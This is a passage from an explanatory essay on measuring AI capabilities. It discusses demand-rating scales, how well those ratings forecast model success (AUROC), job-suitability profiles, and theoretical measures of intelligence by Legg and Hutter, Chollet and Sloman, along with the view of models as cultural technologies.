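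This helps to explain why some studies conclude that models can reason and others that they can't. One small DeepSeek model has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on the three reasoning scales. It gets 90.5% on GSM-8K, the set of primary-school problems, where a typical question requires levels of 2 or less. On the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems that requires levels of about 4 or 5, it gets 13.3%. Either score alone could easily give the wrong impression of the model's reasoning ability.

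The ratings also show that benchmarks often measure something other than what their names suggest. Scores on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, depend largely on whether a model can find the relevant details in a patient's notes. None of the benchmarks studied tested the abilities it was meant to measure across a wide range of levels while keeping other demands low.

### Predicting success on new questions

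If the scales describe real abilities, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate the model's chance of success from a question's ratings. They then compared these programs with a language model trained to make the same prediction from the question's text.

The results are AUROC scores, which measure how well a forecast separates the model's successes from its failures. The score is the probability that the forecast gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

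| What the program had not seen | Forecast from ratings | Forecast from the text |
|---|---|---|
| The question, though it knew the task | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings helped most with unfamiliar benchmarks, where forecasts are most useful. A third method, based on the average meaning of a question's words, fell to 0.48 on those benchmarks, no better than guessing.

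Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, describes these results as roughly 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o. The 0.88 in the study is GPT-4o's AUROC on new questions from familiar tasks, not the percentage of correct forecasts. A forecaster can have high accuracy without being able to tell which questions a model will get right. OpenAI's o1 answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, so a forecaster who always predicted success would be 84.3% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

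The method predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks with an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower figures for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard questions. The method might therefore predict the performance of late-2026 models even less well until someone adds harder questions.

It is also likely to miss elementary failures. The current scales cover only text, so they don't apply to the picture of coffee mugs. Even with text, a rater sees what a question requires of a reader but not what makes it difficult for a particular network. Counting the r's in "barrier" looks trivial to a rater who doesn't know that models process text as tokens. The scale for unusual tasks should give some altered puzzles high ratings, but the car-wash question would probably get low ratings on every scale, so the forecast would be that the model succeeds.

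### Matching profiles to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, used demand ratings to assess which work to give to AI. They tested six models from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 questions. Two language models rated the abilities each question required. The researchers began with 18 abilities, dropped two on which the raters did not agree, and merged the rest into eight groups because some abilities were often required together.

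Prunty and colleagues also surveyed employees in six areas of work, from warehouses to customer service, and kept 410 of 539 responses after checks. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job, such as checking or analysing data. For each activity, they imagined a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. A model's suitability for an activity is the geometric mean of its scores on those abilities, weighted by the points, so a serious weakness lowers the result considerably.

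All six models had similar profiles. They were generally strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, reasoning about tools and causes, and tracking objects that are out of sight. The most capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out for planning and combining information, not for knowledge.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the rest of the ranking hardly changed across activities. A single number would have worked almost as well for choosing among these six models. One reason is that employees gave most of their points to the same few abilities in nearly every activity. The profiles were more useful for choosing which work to hand over to a model. Research, administration and data analysis came out as the best candidates after allowing for the importance of each activity.

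Nobody has yet tested whether these suitability scores predict how well a model does the work. Prunty and colleagues showed that their method could recover the abilities they had given simulated models, but the simulation used the same assumptions as the method. The survey also measured how important each ability is to a job, not the level the job requires. Language may be essential to both a receptionist and a diplomat, but the diplomat needs a higher level. Epoch AI's trials, in which models attempted an office's real tasks, provide much more direct evidence about a particular job, but such trials are harder to run for every job and every new model.

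Prunty and colleagues also acknowledge that their method describes what a task demands of a person. For instance, programmers rely heavily on planning and remembered procedures, but a model may write the same code differently.

### The human scale inside the newer measures

Demand scales depend less on people than z-scores do. Zhou and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they did not simply adopt the psychologists' categories, because some, such as working memory and processing speed, reveal little about machines. A model's ability on their scales also doesn't depend on how any person or other model scored.

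The scales themselves still refer to human performance, however. The task-length scale uses the time a competent person would need. Prunty and colleagues were guided by how many people could meet each level, so level 1 covers what most adults can do and level 5 covers what only a small minority can.

They also point out that a 4 for working memory and a 4 for understanding other minds do not represent equal ability, so a model with a 4 in one and a 3 in the other is not necessarily uneven. To find out whether its profile is jagged, one would have to give people the same questions and compare their pattern of scores with the model's.

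### Measures without people

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter removed people from the definition altogether in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define an agent's intelligence as its average success in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

where V is the agent's expected success in an environment, from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

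This shows that intelligence can have a precise definition without a human reference group. But no general procedure can calculate K, and its value depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this choice affects the results so much that the measure is entirely subjective. The measure also reveals little about jaggedness, because it adds performance across all environments into one number. A realistic scene with coffee mugs takes a very long program to describe, so failing a task in that scene would barely lower the total. Legg has since co-authored *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which compares AI with human cognitive abilities.

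François Chollet, who later designed the ARC-AGI tests, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measure how efficiently a system learns. Any level of skill can be bought with enough practice or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. In simplified form, his measure averages the following over many tasks:

difficulty of the new situations / (prior knowledge + experience)

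Language models' wide knowledge fits the amount of text they train on. A thirteen-year-old has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, and Llama 3 trained on about 100,000 times as many. A model may therefore know far more than a person without being better at learning, and it would probably struggle where its training helps little.

Chollet's measure is hard to apply to commercial models because companies rarely publish what the models were trained on. ARC-AGI-3 applies part of the idea by counting moves, but the count leaves out all the training a model had before the game started. Users also don't usually need to know how efficiently a model learned. Someone who wants a translation needs it to be reliable, however much text the model was trained on.

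Chollet's approach also uses a human scale. He argues that a useful test should cover the kinds of task people can learn and assume only basic knowledge that people share, such as knowledge of objects, numbers and goals. He considers a human reference unavoidable and thinks it is better to state it openly.

### A space of minds, or no mind at all

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed mapping the many combinations of abilities that animals and machines could have, and then explaining which mechanisms produce them. He thought it a mistake to look for a single line between things with minds and things without, or for a single scale from simple minds to advanced ones.

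On this view, a system that proves theorems but miscounts mugs is unusual only because few people combine the two. There was never a reason to expect every mind to acquire abilities in the human order. But Sloman's space of possible minds has no agreed dimensions or distances, so we can't use it to predict which combination of abilities the next model will have. Capability profiles can be seen as an attempt to supply some of those dimensions, though so far researchers have mostly used dimensions of human ability.

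In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. They reject the idea that the models are minds of any kind. People don't ask whether a library is cleverer than a librarian, or expect it to be able to count the chairs in its reading room because it holds books on every subject.

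This comparison explains why models know so much and why they have some of their gaps. A technology that passes on what people have written should do worst with facts that nobody bothers to write down, such as that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. In a 2023 experiment, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik asked what someone could use to draw a circle without a compass. Most children and adults chose a round-bottomed teapot over a ruler, which is more closely associated with compasses but doesn't help with drawing circles. Language models of the time chose the useful object less often.

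The comparison works less well for what models have done since. A library doesn't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game or find the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. Reinforcement learning also gives models practice at finding answers that no text in their training contains. Defenders of the comparison could reply that markets, too, produce results that no participant planned, such as prices, and that people still choose the problems and build the models. That is a fair point about credit, but it doesn't help predict which tasks a model will fail. Treating a model as a cultural technology may still be the best way to study how it changes education or publishing, but finding out whether it can read a particular chart requires testing it on charts.
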